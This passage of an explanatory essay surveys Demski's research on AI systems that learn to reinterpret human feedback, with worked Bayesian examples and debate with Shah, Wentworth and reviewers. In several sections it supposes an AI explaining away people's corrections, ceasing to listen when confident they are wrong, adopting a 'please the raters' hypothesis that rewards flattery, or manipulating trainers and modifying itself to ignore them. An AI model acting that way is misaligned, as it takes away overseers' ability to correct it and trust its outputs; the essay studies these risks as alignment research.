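| 4 of 5 | 68% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 5 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.5% | 0.51 | 0.70 |

So far the learner has changed only how much it trusts the vote. With a wider range of hypotheses, it could also come to treat a vote for A as evidence against A. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rater misread the instructions and picks the worse answer 90% of the time, a 45% chance that the rater is reliable, and a 45% chance that the rater is guessing. After the vote, the probability that A is better is 0.64. If the rater then gets all five check questions wrong, the probability of a misreading rises to 81%, and the probability that A is better falls to 0.18. The first learner could never have gone below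 0.5, because none of its hypotheses made a vote for A count against A.

All of this is ordinary Bayesian updating, as in the earlier table of random clicks. The Dawid–Skene model reweights past votes in a similar way. Demski wants a learner to be able to reinterpret every kind of feedback like this, including kinds whose possible meanings nobody listed in advance.

### What the learner has to keep

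To reinterpret a rating, the learner needs the rating and whatever might later change its meaning, such as who gave it, when, in what words, and what else was on the screen. It also needs more than one hypothesis about what the rating means, and a way to recalculate every conclusion that depended on the rating.

Recalculating is easy for a single probability. In the example, the learner divides out the old factor of 7/3 and multiplies by the new one, about 1.04. A neural reward model has no such factor to remove, because the effect of each rating is spread across its parameters. Developers would have to give the rater's labels less weight and retrain the model.

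The learner also needs evidence about the rater that doesn't come from the disputed ratings. The check questions provided this, but by Demski's argument their answer key is just more feedback. If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, independently of the rater's mistakes, a reliable rater agrees with the key only 82% of the time, and the probability of A ends at 0.54 instead of 0.51. Someone would also have to check the key to know that its error rate is one in ten.

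### The same problem one level up

In the general pattern Demski describes, developers who can't write down what people value can have a system learn it from feedback, but they then have to specify how feedback relates to values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine this relationship. The system could learn it from further feedback, but then it needs a rule for interpreting that feedback, and so on without end.

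Demski thinks that each step still gains something, because people can give rough guidance at every level. Demski proposes a single learner that covers all the levels, so that what it learns at one also applies at the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a sensible starting point at any level. Demski's first design used recursive quantilisers, which choose at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted set of options, and select the scoring rule and the trusted set in the same way. Demski says this design failed to make feedback reinterpretable, because each piece of feedback became an update that stayed fixed.

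*Recursive Quantilizers II*, a follow-up from December 2020, points out a conflict within the goal itself, because a system that can reinterpret any feedback can also explain away people's attempts to correct it. If someone told it to stop, it could conclude that they meant something else. Demski's revised design starts with a literal reading of all the feedback and allows freer readings only in later rounds, so the literal reading always influences the result. Demski concedes that a partly trained system could still stop listening to people when it is sure they are wrong, and by the end of the post suspects that quantilisers are the wrong place to start.

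### Feedback on methods

Sometimes people can see that a system's reasoning is faulty even when they can't fault its answers. Suppose a learner concludes that a good answer is whatever raters will approve of. This hypothesis predicts every rating well, including high ratings for flattery, so more ratings won't count against it. Demski argues that people should be able to reject the hypothesis directly, and calls this process-level feedback. A commenter asked whether it was an established result that ordinary feedback can't remove such hypotheses. Demski had looked for a citation but hadn't found one. The reasoning is sound for a hypothesis that fits the ratings perfectly, since two hypotheses that predict the same ratings keep the same relative odds as more ratings come in.

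A Bayesian learner can easily rule out a hypothesis, but getting it to learn a general lesson from the rejection is harder. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of three versions of "please the raters" and 0.4 to an honest alternative. If a person rules out one version, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the other two versions rise to 0.25 each, even though they are nearly the same as the one the person rejected.

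A second model that learned which hypotheses people reject would be just as likely to go wrong, and people would have no way to correct it. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* therefore calls for hypotheses that can count for or against each other and themselves. In the discussion below the post, Demski explains why this is technically difficult. The learner's belief in a hypothesis could depend partly on what that hypothesis implies about itself. A new observation would directly change the learner's belief in some hypotheses, which would in turn change its belief in others that those hypotheses support or oppose. Demski didn't know how such a learner should update and thought it might have to violate Bayes' rule.

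### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that so much was necessary. Just treating feedback as uncertain often helps, and Shah suspected that this is the main reason error models like Bradley–Terry succeed.

Demski replied under *Recursive Quantilizers II* that such a model works well for current systems but must ultimately treat the most common choice as the best one. That is wrong when people make a mistake more often than not, as in the puzzle about Linda. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* also accepts that uncertain feedback is useful, but argues that systematic biases require feedback the learner can reinterpret. Demski's argument is stronger here, because random error can't account for a shared bias. But correcting one known bias, such as a liking for praise, doesn't require a learner that works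 at every level.

Shah also doubted that people are good at giving feedback on methods, because when they think about a rule in the abstract, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski answered that the system should be able to use feedback at any level but needn't receive it at every level, since some advice, such as how to reason about probabilities, applies to all of them. This addresses the worry that people would have to give too much feedback, but not that their feedback would be bad. If abstract advice is wrong, applying it at every level spreads the mistake.

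Shah also argued that a model trained with a simple error model could still develop a subtle understanding of people and interpret instructions sensibly. Today's chatbots support this, since they can usually tell from context whether "weird" is a complaint. But they use that ability when they read a request, while the standard reward-model loss used at the start of the process treats every click on A the same, regardless of who clicked or why.

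Shah and Demski's longest disagreement was about whether the order of feedback should matter. Shah argued that if it does, a few early mistakes could determine how the system interprets all later feedback, but if it doesn't, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski's solution was to keep all the feedback in one pool and restart training whenever more arrives. In each round, the system would reinterpret the whole pool using its interpretation from the previous round. Demski accepted that constant retraining isn't feasible in practice and offered it as an ideal to approximate. Shah still thought the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and they left the question unresolved.

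The Dawid–Skene algorithm supports part of each position. Its estimates of the raters' reliability improve from round to round, even though the order of the votes makes no difference. But a bad starting guess can still lead it to the wrong solution.

### Feedback as communication

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, suggested a different starting point in a comment on Demski's agenda and developed it in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. He proposes that the learner should assume the person is trying to tell it something, and infer why they chose this message and not another. Wentworth compares this to the word game Codenames, in which players guess words from a one-word clue. "Blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said something like "weather", so "sky" and "sapphire" is the better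 guess.

In Wentworth's notation, $X$ is what the person means and "$M$" is the message. The learner starts with $P_0$, its belief if it takes the message literally, then updates on the fact that the person chose the message to get $X$ across:

$$P_1(X \mid \text{“}M\text{”}) \propto P\big(\text{“}M\text{” maximises } P_0(X \mid \text{“}M\text{”}) \,\big|\, X\big)\; P_0(X \mid \text{“}M\text{”}).$$

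Suppose a rater can call an answer "fine" or "excellent", and the learner thinks that merely acceptable and excellent answers are equally common. Taken literally, "fine" is true of both, so it leaves the odds even. But a rater who wanted to convey that an answer was excellent would have called it that, so the learner can infer that a "fine" answer is merely acceptable. The learner can then assume that the rater expects this inference, reinterpret the rating accordingly, and repeat the process until its interpretation stops changing.

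Real people don't plan their words so carefully, so Wentworth would replace the perfect communicator with a rough model of a human one. If 20% of raters choose at random between the words that are literally true, raters overall will call an excellent answer "fine" 10% of the time. "Fine" then means "merely acceptable" with probability 1/1.1, or 91%.

The hope is that a system whose initial model of people is close enough could correct the remaining errors by itself. It might even treat its own source code as a message from its programmers and recognise a bug as something they didn't intend. Wentworth admits that the idea solves basically none of the core problems of alignment, because the system still needs to start with a good enough model of people and their values.

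Demski agreed that a learner has to treat feedback as an attempt to communicate, and said the quantiliser design lacked this. But Demski objected that Wentworth's approach builds in one model of communication, which the system may never be able to move beyond. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism and said there was essentially no theory showing how a system could move beyond its initial model.

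Other research suggests that the initial model could be quite wrong. Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto, in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, point out that earlier models of cooperative communication assume the two sides share all relevant knowledge. Raters, however, often know little about how a system will use their answers. Someone who clicks on A to finish a paid task may not be trying to tell the learner anything, but a learner that looks for hidden meaning in that click will still find some. The approach suits deliberate teaching better, as when people praised a virtual dog for improving.

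### A peer review of the agenda

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who wrote the text, reviewed the agenda for the Alignment Forum in June 2021. They argued that learning what feedback means poses the original problem again, because the learner would need trustworthy feedback to do it. Putting all the levels into one learner doesn't remove the difficulty. If a preference for simplicity guides every level, something still has to tell the learner when it is applying that preference badly. A learner that examines itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and different learners may reach different conclusions about the same feedback.

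The reviewers also found language an awkward example because it has no single correct use. A novelist and a journalist follow different standards, and a system can't get closer to both at once. The same problem applies to ratings. If one person calls an answer "weird" as a compliment and another as a complaint, the learner should interpret each correctly, but doing so doesn't determine which of them it should please.

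They noted that the agenda describes desirable properties without showing that a safe system needs them, though they acknowledged that Demski had since given further arguments. They were hopeful about the direction and didn't see the lack of solutions as a failure, since a research agenda is meant to set out open problems.

### "Complete Feedback" and "Judgements"

Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity* collects ten posts on these problems and ends with two later ones. "Complete Feedback" (2024) returns to the hypothesis that whatever raters reward is good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a trainer can give or withhold rewards but cannot tell the system that this hypothesis is false. Demski calls feedback complete if the trainer can correct anything in the system, including its beliefs about what feedback means.

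For the business plan in the last section, this would let a developer tell the learner directly that praise has no value there, instead of hoping it will infer this from more votes. The system should also distinguish legitimate feedback from feedback it could get by manipulating people, and not trust the latter. Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because trainers still have to notice the bad hypotheses and teach the system what counts as legitimate.

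A commenter raised the problem that training could undo such corrections. If the trainer deletes a belief that predicts the data well, and training keeps rewarding accurate predictions, the system will tend to relearn something equivalent. A developer who wants a correction to last would have to change the training objective as well as the belief.

In "Judgements: Merging Prediction and Evidence" (2025), Demski questions the usual division between hypotheses, which make predictions, and evidence, which tests them. Demski uses the analogy of a betting market in which a share in a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true, so the share's price works like a probability. Normally a judge settles the bet, but one can also think of the judge as a trader with unlimited money who buys every share in a true proposition for $1. A less certain source of evidence is then a trader who pushes the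 price towards some value between 0 and 1, or who has limited money. This resembles Richardson's distinction between the probability a source reports and how far the learner trusts it.

Suppose two traders, each with $50, disagree about the rater who failed the check. One thinks the rater is reliable and values a share in "A is better" at 90 cents. The other thinks the rater is guessing and values it at 50 cents. If each trader influences the price in proportion to their money, the share starts at 70 cents. Both then bet on whether the rater will get each check question right, splitting their money between the two outcomes according to their beliefs. After two right answers and three wrong ones, the first trader has about $2.50 left, and the share price has fallen to 51 cents. Bayes' rule gives the same price. The original vote has lost nearly all its influence, even though nobody has settled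 the bet on A.

Demski thinks this approach matters most for questions without reliable answers. In mathematics, a system can train against answers that someone can check. On philosophical questions, people's intuitions about the conclusion may be no more reliable than the arguments for it, so each has to count as evidence about the other. A commenter objected that the final conclusions would then depend only on the intuitions the system started with, so people with different intuitions would reach different answers. Ratings have the same problem when a dataset contains no trusted checks, because traders who predict the majority's votes make money whether or not the majority is right.

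### How far anyone has implemented it

The full proposal remains theoretical. Joel Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, reviewed recursive quantilisers alongside other frameworks and found that AI safety researchers had paid them little or no attention. Saarinen planned a small experiment to compare the frameworks. "Complete Feedback" still leaves open what such a system could provably learn and how to stop it from manipulating its trainers or modifying itself to ignore them.

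Some working methods reinterpret feedback in narrower ways. I-SABL learns what a trainer's silence means, and the Dawid–Skene model learns which answers a rater tends to confuse. Both choose among interpretations that their designers specified in advance. If a rater used "weird" to mean "bad", neither method could learn this unless its designers had included that possibility in the model.
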